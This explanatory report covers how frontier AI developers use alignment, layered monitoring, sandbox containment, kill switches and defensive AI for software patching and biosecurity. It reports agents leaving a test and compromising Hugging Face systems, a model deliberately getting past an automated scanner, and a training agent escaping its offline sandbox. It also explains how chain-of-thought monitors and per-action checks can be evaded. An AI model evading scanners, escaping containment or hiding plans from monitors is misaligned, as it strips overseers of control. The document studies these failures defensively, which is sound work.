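# Defensive AI systems, alignment research and monitoring as responses to rapidly advancing frontier models

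## What developers are responding to, and what they propose

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described how the company plans to address the risks of fast-improving AI models. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI will keep seeking technical solutions to alignment and monitoring, build defensive systems, and hold back further scaling on its own when it needs to. He did not expect this to be enough, and added that "broader interventions are required."

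Alignment is the work of getting a model to act as its developers and users intend. Monitoring means watching what a model does, and where possible how it reasons, for signs of harm. Defensive systems are AI systems that protect computers, and perhaps eventually public health, against attack. Scaling means training models with ever more computing power. Pachocki regards it as the main driver of progress in AI.

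### The systems in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train these models in two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens behavior that scores well. RL has made models much better at working through a problem in writing before they answer. This written reasoning is called the model's chain of thought.

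An agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser, a terminal or other agents. Developers usually train and test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agents can reach. They also run monitors, automated systems that examine a model's reasoning, actions or internal activity for signs of harm.

Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" because developers build a model by repeatedly running one simple optimization step. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside the result but cannot fully describe how the whole works. Pachocki expects that, on the current path, the next few years will bring capability jumps at least as large as those since 2023, with AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the bounds of an internal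 test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites the incident as a reason for stronger industry-wide standards.

### The measures

Pachocki divides alignment into two parts. Goal alignment concerns whether a model tries to accomplish the goal it is given, which includes knowing whose instructions take precedence. Value alignment concerns whether it follows general principles, such as honesty, when its objectives are unclear or its surroundings unfamiliar, and he considers this the part that matters in the long run. Training can reward good behavior only in the situations it includes, and more capable models end up working in situations increasingly unlike those. When the good behavior does not generalize, the result is misalignment, in which the model acts against what its developer or user intended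 without being told to. Testing is of limited help because a model may recognize that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave differently outside the test. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cautions against assuming "alignment by default" from current training methods, since lessons from earlier models may not hold for later ones.

Because nobody can yet predict from theory how a model will generalize, Pachocki considers monitoring, the ability to check alignment by observation, arguably more important for now than alignment techniques themselves. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the model's chain of thought, but he concedes that the company's own evaluations show this method becoming less dependable. Monitorability means how reliably a monitor can detect bad behavior from what a model writes and does. Monitors can also examine a model's internal numerical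 states, using small classifiers called activation probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) places these probes at the bottom of a stack, followed by AI reviewers, investigating agents and finally human responders. Two numbers describe how well any monitor performs: recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags.

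Defensive systems act on the world outside the model. They find and repair software flaws, detect intrusions and respond to attacks. Pachocki also wants them to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new protections, and he mentions engineered pathogens among the dangers. OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders a real but possibly temporary advantage. The company also lists decades-old obstacles, including insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which a better model does not remove by itself. Pachocki sees the need for defense as the strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly, which is in tension with his promise to hold scaling back.

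Withholding scaling means not starting or continuing to train a more capable model until safeguards catch up. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week halt in RL on models meant for release and a hold on its largest planned run while it tested smaller ones. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that in September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a containment failure. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks. But Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling "as needed" states no trigger, so OpenAI decides when it is needed. In a commentary that shares the title of Pachocki's essay, *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praised the essay's candor but objected that OpenAI was making no attempt to steer its research away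 from recursive self-improvement.

A company that stops alone also puts itself at a disadvantage, which the broader interventions are meant to remove. Pachocki wants today's voluntary company policies to become mandatory safety bars, enforced by third-party auditors, government agencies or international bodies. In November he made the proposal more specific. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for common limits measured partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until monitoring had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, then called for industry-wide limits on how far AI should surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve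 human control*.

How to measure model capabilities and enforce limits remains unsettled. Pachocki admits that perplexity does not capture the large gains from chain-of-thought reasoning and that developers test on different data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing his company's curve, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. InfoCom observes that Altman and Brockman left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

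### Three sources of harm

How much these measures can prevent depends on the source of the harm. Misuse is harm that a person causes with a model's help, as when a criminal asks a model for a way into a hospital's network and the model provides one. In such a case, the problem may be that the model does exactly what it is told.

A misaligned agent can cause harm without a malicious user. OpenAI describes a model that, during a long task, took a series of steps to get past an automated scanner and openly stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. The extreme case is loss of control, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also covers autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

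A developer cannot control how an outside attacker uses a comparable model. The attacker may be running an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, or a copy made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives the example of an adversary who copies a model's hacking skills and uses them in attacks the original would have refused to assist. Developers can make copying harder. In OpenAI's internal test, automated attackers' attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with newer ones. The test measured only one route, and a copy can also learn from ordinary answers, including harmless ones about programming. OpenAI acknowledges that skills learned from those answers may carry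 over to attacks.

Misuse and misalignment can overlap. Pachocki thinks that a very capable agent trained and instructed to do harm is likely to go beyond its operator's intent, so that misuse becomes misalignment partway through. The distinction is still useful to developers because different measures address different problems.

| Measure | Sources of harm it addresses | What it leaves uncovered |
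|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Misaligned agents; misuse, when the model refuses a harmful request | Outside attackers whose models lack the training |
| Monitoring | Misuse and misaligned agents on systems that the developer can watch | Outside attackers who run models on their own machines |
| Defensive systems | Outside attackers, and also misuse or misaligned agents that strike a protected target | Misuse aimed at unprotected targets; misaligned agents that abuse access they legitimately hold |
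| Withheld scaling | Misuse and misalignment of models that the developer does not train | Misuse and misalignment of existing models; outside attackers with models from elsewhere |
| Broader interventions | All three sources, among developers whom the rules bind | Outside attackers with open-weight models already in circulation, or with models from developers beyond the rules |

Even if a developer completely solved alignment and monitoring for its own models, outside attackers could remain as dangerous as before. Only defensive systems and rules that bind other developers directly address that threat.

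### Defense in depth

Developers use several safeguards at once because each has gaps, and harm should then occur only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defense in depth, and it works less well when the safeguards fail on the same cases.

Suppose that three safeguards each miss 10% of harmful attempts. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 harmful attempts, 10 succeed. If the three safeguards miss exactly the same attempts, the share is 10%, and 1,000 succeed. In general, for safeguards A, B and C:

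P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Suppose safeguards A, B and C each miss 10% of cases, but B misses half of the cases A misses, and C misses half of those that remain. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 2.5%, which is 25 times the 0.1% expected if their failures were independent. Separate tests could still show a miss rate of only 10% for each, so a builder has to test the safeguards together on the same cases.

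A weaker monitor can also be a better addition than a stronger one if its misses overlap less with those of the existing monitor. If the existing monitor misses 10% of harmful cases, adding one that misses only 5%, all of them cases the first also misses, lowers the joint miss rate to 5%. Adding one that misses 20%, independently of the first, lowers it to 2%.

AI safeguards are likely to fail on the same cases. Two monitors that read the same chain of thought will both miss a plan that the model never writes down. The scanner episode exposed another weakness, shared by safeguards that judge one action at a time, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. OpenAI paused internal use of the model involved and added monitoring of whole sequences. Attackers make shared failures more likely because they try variations until something gets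 through, which leads them to the cases that all the safeguards miss.

Extra layers of safeguards can also block more harmless work. If each of three safeguards wrongly flags 1% of harmless cases, independently of the others, and any single flag blocks the work, the system blocks 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of harmless cases.

### From training to release

Each layer matters more at some stages of a model's life than at others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, distinguishes alignment, containment in sandboxes, blocking safeguards (classifiers that detect and stop dangerous requests and actions) and monitoring that can trigger a response. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next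 stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. The model has not finished its safety training at this point. Researchers may also run it in larger configurations than the public ever will (日本時事新聞 mentions 10,000 agents working on one mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that no one inspects individually. OpenAI therefore trains frontier models without internet access, behind nested barriers: sandboxes with narrow permissions, virtual machines that separate a job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. It also uses teams of its strongest models to continually test whether the barriers hold.

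Developers' layered safeguards have not always held. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have kept it offline. Another layer, monitoring, caught the behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the job, according to 日本時事新聞.

In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central switch that cuts off a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the switch works at the point where the model generates output, so it does not depend on each researcher's code, and that all requests fail if Control Room goes down. The 35 seconds do not include the time staff spend deciding whether to give the order. Every research job that involves agents must also link to an approved safety case,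 a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats a fully rigorous case, of the kind required in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal still out of reach.

Internal deployment begins when employees use the model for real work, outside the sandbox. The model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, so alignment, classifiers and monitoring replace containment as the main safeguards. Before this step, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and monitorability, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work to see how the new model behaves. OpenAI monitors every frontier-model request, looking especially for data leaving the company or sensitive information going to unauthorized recipients, according to 日本時事新聞.

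Public release brings more users and settings, and some users will try to cause harm. Alignment and classifiers remain the main protections at the moment of use. Before releasing its most capable models, OpenAI also has outside parties test them, and it reviews alerts from internal deployment for signs that the model's underlying behavior has changed. After release, it relies more on investigation, in which agents and people search for users who misuse the model and for cases where the model itself has misbehaved. An investigator can connect activity across several accounts, which a classifier that judges a single request cannot do. OpenAI also restricts access to the strongest capabilities. Its Daybreak program offers advanced cybersecurity functions to vetted defenders and researchers, and its Rosalind model gives vetted life scientists similar access in biology.

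## Finding and repairing software flaws before attackers use them

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the developers meant to prevent, such as reading private data or taking control of a machine. An exploit is an input or program that uses the mistake, and a patch is a change to the code that removes it. Defensive AI systems are meant to get a patch to users before an attacker has an exploit.

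Models have made finding software flaws fast and cheap. People still have to agree that a flaw is real, accept a change to their code and install it on every affected machine. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, have each found far more flaws than anyone has repaired.

### From a suspected flaw to an installed update

The first step is to choose which code to examine. Staff decide which systems the agents may access, and ordinary inventory tools list the programs in use and the shared components they depend on. A model can then rank the candidates, for instance by whether a component handles data from strangers on the internet. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes how the company did this for its own systems, in a sprint involving more than 250 people and over 100 service areas. Its coding agent, Codex, helped draw up the inventory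 and merged existing findings into one backlog. When the records were ambiguous, people decided which team was responsible for a system, because a flaw that belongs to no team tends to stay unrepaired. After OpenAI turned its ownership records into data that agents could use, teams accepted responsibility for 90.6% of the findings that reached them.

Static analyzers and fuzzers have long been used to find software flaws. A static analyzer searches code for patterns that often indicate a mistake, without running the program. A fuzzer runs the program millions of times on altered inputs, records the crashes, and keeps the inputs that reach new parts of the code for further alteration. Fuzzers are good at finding crashes, but they often fail to get past a check that requires one exact value, and they miss flaws that cause no crash, such as a forgotten permission check. A language model can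 work from the code's apparent purpose. It can check whether the rest of the program passes a function the kind of input that function was written to handle, and flag mismatches as possible flaws that still need to be confirmed. It can also write starting inputs that take a fuzzer deeper into the program.

To confirm a suspected flaw, an agent builds the software in an isolated environment and tries to trigger the predicted failure. Error detectors record what went wrong, which gives a reviewer evidence that does not depend on the model's explanation. OpenAI found that this step needs a realistic copy of the surrounding services and settings, and that preparing such copies limited how much it could validate. It therefore began with a few services where it could repeat the process reliably. It recommends destroying each environment after use so one run cannot affect the next.

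Confirming flaws also involves rating their severity and removing duplicates. OpenAI's agents at first assigned severity labels that were too broad and varied with their instructions. Staff responded with a fixed scoring guide, repeatable tests of the agents' ratings and spot checks. Duplicates made up 37% of the findings, and OpenAI stopped sending findings to teams until it had improved its process for removing them.

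A model then writes a patch, which is difficult because the patch must remove the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else. Suppose a program crashes when a file's stated size is larger than the amount of data it contains. A poor patch rejects only the file that caused the crash in testing, while a better one compares the stated size with the real size wherever the program reads such files.

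Testing a patch takes several checks because a bad patch can pass any one of them. The agent first repeats the original attack, which should now fail. It then runs the project's test suite, a collection of small programs that check whether the software still behaves as before. The poor patch in the example would pass both checks because it blocks only the known file. To expose it, a fuzzer or a second model has to try variations of the attack, and a person who knows the code has to judge whether the patch fixes the cause. Toby Murray points out in *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks* that an AI system that can exploit flaws automatically can also help defenders confirm that a patch works.

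The finder then reports the flaw to the maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a piece of software. They may accept the patch, rewrite it or reject it. According to Anthropic's May 2026 report, the industry convention is usually for the finder to make a flaw public 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available if the patch is ready within those 90 days. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn the details.

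Some flaws affect so many products that a private report to one project is not enough. OpenAI has proposed a longer process for these flaws, described in Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and build a fix, and frontier models look for ways around it. Selected distributors, hosting companies and security vendors then get early notice so they can adapt the fix to older releases or prepare filters that block attacks. Governments are notified next, followed by a wider group of operators, and after publication the responders help install the fix. An organization's place in the order depends on whom it protects, how long it needs to act and whether it can keep a secret. Maintainers make the final decision, and each participant receives only the details it needs for its job.

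Last, operators install the update. Phones and browsers often do this automatically. A hospital or a factory usually has to test the update first and find a time when it can restart its machines. Publishing the patch puts these slower operators at greater risk, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and work out what the flaw was.

The two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, show how little time this can leave. Calif, a security company, found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both. According to *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*, an opinion piece in Hindustan Times by a cybersecurity researcher at Vanderbilt University, the maintainers received the reports in August 2026 and released the fix in October after two months of work. Although the finders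 had followed the reporting procedure well, Amazon saw someone try to exploit the flaws four days before they became public, when the fix was not yet out. Within days of publication, attackers were using them to break into systems in four countries. The US National Security Agency told organizations to take their websites offline if they could not update at once, and several European governments took down some of theirs.

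### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best controlled test of automated repair is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems had to find flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, prove that the flaws existed and patch them. The organizers had planted flaws in the code. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company whose system came second, explains that the scoring also rewarded speed and accuracy, and that the rules prohibited human help during the run. The competition tested only the steps from search to tested patch, because the organizers had already chosen the code and no maintainer had to accept the patches.

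ARPA-H, a US health research agency that was a partner in the competition, reports in *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* that the teams together found 54 planted flaws across 63 challenges and patched 43. DARPA reports the same result as 86% found and 68% patched. It describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams found, but 43 of 54 would be 80%, so 68% must be the share of all 63 challenges. DARPA's award ceremony slides, *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, count 70 known flaws instead, which lowers the results to 77% and 61%.

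These totals combine the work of seven systems, so a buyer of any one of them should expect less. They were also much higher than in the semifinal a year earlier, when teams found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. But the semifinal used five code repositories and the final used 28, so the two rounds were not the same test.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, an assessment of another tool's warning or a combination of these, so $152 is not the cost of a complete repair. The teams spent about $359,000 on computing and models, or roughly $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched. That figure overstates what a single system would cost, because seven teams were searching the same code. A successful patch took 45 minutes on average.

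The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organizers had not planted, 12 in Java code and six in C. They produced 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java. The sample is small, but it suggests that success on planted flaws does not carry over evenly to every language. *SoK* (2026), an academic study of the competing systems, finds both real technical advances and unresolved limitations. After the final, DARPA offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to apply their systems to important software, and tracked how the teams worked with maintainers. By March 2026 the teams had found 83 more vulnerabilities, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

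Planted flaws make a useful test because the organizers know which ones the systems missed. Companies that search real software can report how many flaws they found, but they don't know what share of the total that is.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, to examine their own software. Anthropic also used the model to scan open-source projects. *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (Ticong, 2026) reports that this scan flagged about 23,000 potential flaws. Openwall (2026), a security group, reproduces Anthropic's count of reports and repairs.

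OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June with Trail of Bits. Specialists reproduce each finding, remove duplicates and test the proposed changes before maintainers see them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) gives the totals from the project's dashboard. OpenAI has also tested a more automated system on the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. Researchers reviewed the results of that test only after agents had written the patches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026).

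| Program | Suspected flaws or findings | Reproduced or reported | Patches written | Fixes that maintainers accepted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, open-source scan, 22 May 2026 | 23,019 | 1,596 reported | Not given | 97 known | Ticong; Openwall |
| Patch the Planet, 25 October 2026 | 1,995 | Not given separately | 679 | 466 | Exame |
| Linux run, mid-October 2026 | 2,308 | 1,724 reproduced | For 948 flaws | Accounts differ | The Indian Express |

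None of these columns counts the machines on which operators have installed a fix, which is the number that matters to an attacker.

Glasswing's repair rate drew criticism. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, calculated that maintainers had patched about 6% of the flaws Anthropic had reported. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the low number odd and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. The rate was low partly because the project was less than two months old and the usual disclosure period is 90 days, so many maintainers still had time left. They also seem to have worked on the worst flaws first. According to a news story reposted on longform.social, there were 75 repairs from 530 reports of high or critical severity, or 14%. Schneier's objection about details is harder to answer, since outsiders cannot check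 the severity of a flaw that Anthropic has not described. The same applies to the more than 10,000 serious flaws that partners found in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

The Linux run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each of 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. Agents had reproduced the 1,724 flaws within 30 hours. It is less clear whether users are safer yet. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) notes that one outlet, CyberScoop, described the flaws as patched, while another, TechCrunch, wrote only that OpenAI had prepared patches. OpenAI was more careful than the headlines, writing that AI patches can be correct and robust when human experts guide the revisions.

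According to a third-party summary, *Scaling Verified AI Access for Cyber Defenders*, OpenAI says Codex Security, its agent for scanning code and proposing patches, has contributed to repairs of more than 3,000 serious flaws. "Contributed" could mean anything from finding the flaw to writing the final patch.

Google's Big Sleep searches for flaws. In November 2024, Google reported that the system had found an exploitable one in SQLite, a widely used database, before the code reached an official release. Google's CodeMender writes patches and tests them before a researcher reviews them. When Google announced CodeMender in October 2025, it reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of the system's fixes over six months. That figure is older and much smaller than those from the 2026 programs, but it counts accepted repairs, which most announcements leave out.

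People outside the AI companies have checked the results of this work in a few cases. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a November 2026 report by two European Union cybersecurity bodies, ENISA and CERT-EU, which used models from OpenAI and others to review 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 potential issues from the review and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. CERT Polska later confirmed that the manufacturer's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. In both cases experts worked alongside the models, so the results do not show how accurate the models are alone.

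### Why maintainers fall behind

Accuracy matters to maintainers because they have to investigate false reports too. If 95% of reports are real, as in the European review, they must read an average of 1.05 reports to find one real flaw, compared with ten if only one report in ten is real. A sender can use a model to produce a plausible false report in seconds, while the maintainer may need hours to disprove it.

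Many maintainers are volunteers who were already behind, and they now receive many poor AI-generated reports. *OpenAI Launches Full-Scale Effort to Patch Open-Source Bugs* describes how these reports take attention away from critical flaws. Good reports also add to the workload. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Slowing down eases the load on maintainers but leaves flaws open for longer, and the PHP case shows that someone else may find them independently in the meantime.

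Patch the Planet tries to ease the problem by paying specialists to do the checking and by supplying patches with the reports. By its own numbers, this seems to help only partly. By late October, maintainers had accepted about 69% of the patches written, a good rate, but two-thirds of the findings had no patch. The 68 projects had received an average of 29 findings each. At the pace of the first months, the 1,529 findings without an accepted fix would take more than a year to clear even if the search stopped, although some may turn out to need no fix.

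Patches can break things that used to work. In October Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that projects had already accepted from the program and found 21 such regressions. Sixteen affected how the software functioned, four affected its building or testing, and one slowed it down. That is up to one regression for every six changes, in a process that includes experienced engineers. Trail of Bits found none that broke a security protection, but it was assessing its own work. The review also does not show how many patches block one version of an attack but leave the underlying cause in place. Users complain about regressions, but an incomplete fix may go unnoticed until an attacker tries another version.

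Agents that look for software flaws should reproduce each flaw and remove duplicates before sending a report, and should attach the evidence and a tested patch. They should match the pace of their reports to how fast the recipients can deal with them, and send the most severe flaws first. Any public tally should give accepted fixes at least as much prominence as findings.

### Systems that nobody updates

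An accepted fix protects only the machines that receive it. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* quotes an ARPA-H director's estimate that health care takes 491 days on average to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. A system that writes a patch in 45 minutes saves little of that time if the delay comes from testing medical devices or finding staff. Based on its Linux run, OpenAI advised assuming that a well-resourced attacker with an ordinary account on an out-of-date operating system effectively has full control of it.

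Some systems will never get an update, because the manufacturer has closed, the software is too old or a restart would interrupt an essential service. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter from August 2026, recommends compensating controls for these systems, meaning protections around a flaw that remains in place, such as a filter in front of the machine or a network that keeps it off the internet. The letter also recommends checking that the controls work, and proposes judging progress by how many organizations have protection, how quickly they contain attacks and whether fixes work. These would be better measures than the number of flaws found, though harder to collect.

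A critic of the letter quoted in CPO Magazine wants governments to fund basic security measures before AI, such as taking industrial controllers off the public internet, dividing networks into separate sections, and making someone responsible for each system's security. Murray agrees that organizations with mature security practices will benefit most from AI. The objection is persuasive for a small water utility, which may have no one to read an AI system's findings. It is weaker for widely shared open-source code, because a single repair can protect thousands of organizations that never use AI themselves.

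OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to repair old software versions that no longer get security updates. It has also imagined a system that permanently scans the whole internet and either alerts the owners of vulnerable sites or repairs the sites itself. Automatic repair would reach machines that their owners neglect, but it would also change software on machines whose owners may not know about it, and repairs sometimes break things. OpenAI has also asked a narrower question, whether governments or operators should use a vulnerability to repair systems that they own or may legally manage but can no longer log in to. This is legally simpler, but the risk of breaking the system is the same.

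### Who gets the strongest models first

An agent that can prove a flaw is real can also use it to attack. OpenAI accepts that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge. Removing the dangerous skill would also remove much of the defensive value, so developers instead control who may use the skill.

OpenAI offers access to its models' cybersecurity capabilities in tiers. The public models refuse some cybersecurity requests. In April 2026, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* announced that OpenAI was expanding its access program to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, with a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less. Since August, OpenAI's Daybreak program has offered a Blue tier for general defense and a Red tier for authorized security research with more advanced models. In November, OpenAI released a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, first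 to a limited number of Red customers.

Anthropic has been more restrictive. In June it added about 150 organizations to Glasswing's original 50, each of which had to meet its security requirements, and in April it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, as TechInformed reported. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument for wider access, which is that attackers can already do real harm with mid-tier models. If that is right, a narrow program holds back more defenders than attackers. Anthropic's caution makes more sense if the strongest models enable attacks that mid-tier models don't, so both companies could be right, but about different models.

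The general argument for staged access is that it temporarily preserves defenders' head start over attackers. Defenders also have direct access to their own code, which outside attackers often lack. According to a US National Academies report, summarized in Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks*, restrictions may give defenders more time, but long-term security will depend much more on resilient systems because the capabilities will spread anyway.

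Large organizations that already have good security teams tend to benefit first. Small hospitals and town governments benefit later, if at all, and attackers may turn to them as better-defended targets become harder to breach. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for essential services. Exame points out that recipients get access to tools rather than the money itself. OpenAI also reaches smaller organizations through security companies that run the models for them. This solves their staffing problem, but it makes the security companies partly responsible for preventing abuse, and an attacker who compromised one of these companies could expose all its customers.

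Wider access also increases the chance of leakage. An approved user may be dishonest or have their account stolen, and any organization that receives early warning may leak details of an unrepaired flaw. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber include stricter identity checks, extra monitoring and more frequent contact between the model and OpenAI when a request involves high-risk behavior. These measures help prevent misuse of the model but do much less to protect flaw details, which a recipient can pass on without using the model again. OpenAI's disclosure process addresses this by giving each participant only the information it needs and revisiting the timetable after a leak.

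This arrangement also gives the developer power over defenders. According to Mint's *America needs a 911 line for cybersecurity*, frontier models helped OpenCode, a company that makes a coding tool, defend itself during a 48-hour attack in October 2026 until their safety filters blocked further help. OpenCode had already applied to OpenAI's program, and its acceptance happened to arrive during the attack. Some security researchers similarly complain that the Blue tier's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails. Refusals don't hinder those attackers, but they may leave a defender who relies on a developer's service without help during an attack.

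The Mint article proposes an emergency line through which a victim could get monitored access to unrestricted models for, say, 72 hours. Government would verify the caller, and lying to it would be a crime. The proposal would reduce the role of luck, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA already knows nearly 7,800 critical-infrastructure organizations through its free scanning service. But an attacker might stage an emergency to get access, and verification would have to work within minutes. Government control also creates a risk that defenders could lose access. Murray recounts that in June the US government caused Anthropic to block access to its most advanced models over fears of misuse by foreign adversaries. An organization that builds its defense around one restricted model should have a fallback in case it loses access.

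A developer could limit these problems by matching access more closely to the risk of each task. Reading one's own code, checking a patch and investigating an intrusion carry less risk than developing exploits for other people's systems, so they could be open to many more users, with logging and a quick way to appeal refusals. The strictest checks would then apply to exploit development. The tasks can never be fully separated, because confirming a flaw sometimes requires an exploit, but proof that the user controls the target can settle many of the difficult cases.

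### OpenAI's proposals to governments

In its October 2026 blueprint for cyber defenders, OpenAI addresses the remaining gaps. It wants governments to require four groups to secure the systems they control: frontier developers, inference providers that host and run models, deployers that offer models or applications to the public, and users. It also asks governments to encourage investment in cybersecurity, help modernize defenses, strengthen public institutions and put advanced AI into defenders' hands. OpenAI says developers should apply lessons from incidents with their own agents to alignment, monitoring and incident response.

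Including inference providers is useful because many people who use an open-weight model rent the hardware to run it, and a host could notice an attack that the model's developer would never see. The duty would not help against attackers who run a model on their own machines. The duty on users is harder to apply. A large bank can comply, but a rural clinic that already takes over a year to install patches needs money and staff before a legal requirement does any good.

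The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots* reports that a US executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the discovery and patching of vulnerabilities. The order also promotes defensive AI for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A clearinghouse could stop several AI programs from reporting the same flaw to the same maintainer, and could direct help to the projects with the largest backlogs. It would still need maintainers with time to write or review fixes, and operators able to install them.

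## Guarding against biological misuse, inside the model and outside it

A software maker can repair every copy of a vulnerable program by sending out an update. The closest equivalent for the human body is a vaccine, which people have to develop, test, manufacture and inject into one person at a time while the disease spreads. Coller, in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, recalls that scientists designed a candidate coronavirus vaccine in 2020 within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published, and that the United States had doses by the end of the year. The Group of 7 has since endorsed a goal of 100 days from identifying a dangerous pathogen to having a vaccine. Coller thinks even that could be too slow for a designed pathogen, because the first sign of it may be patients who are already sick.

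Prevention and early detection therefore matter more than they do in cybersecurity. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run classifiers that block what the training misses. Outside the model, companies that make DNA check what their customers order, and health agencies look for unfamiliar pathogens. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organization RAND warns that no single safeguard is enough and recommends restricting access, screening precursors, detecting misuse, and preparing deterrence and response.

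### What is known about the threat

The largest public test of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory is a randomized trial from the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. One group could use the internet but not AI tools, while the other could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that stood in for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

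The trial's main outcome was completion of the three core tasks, which four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters and also with AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and its null result therefore does not show that the models were no help.

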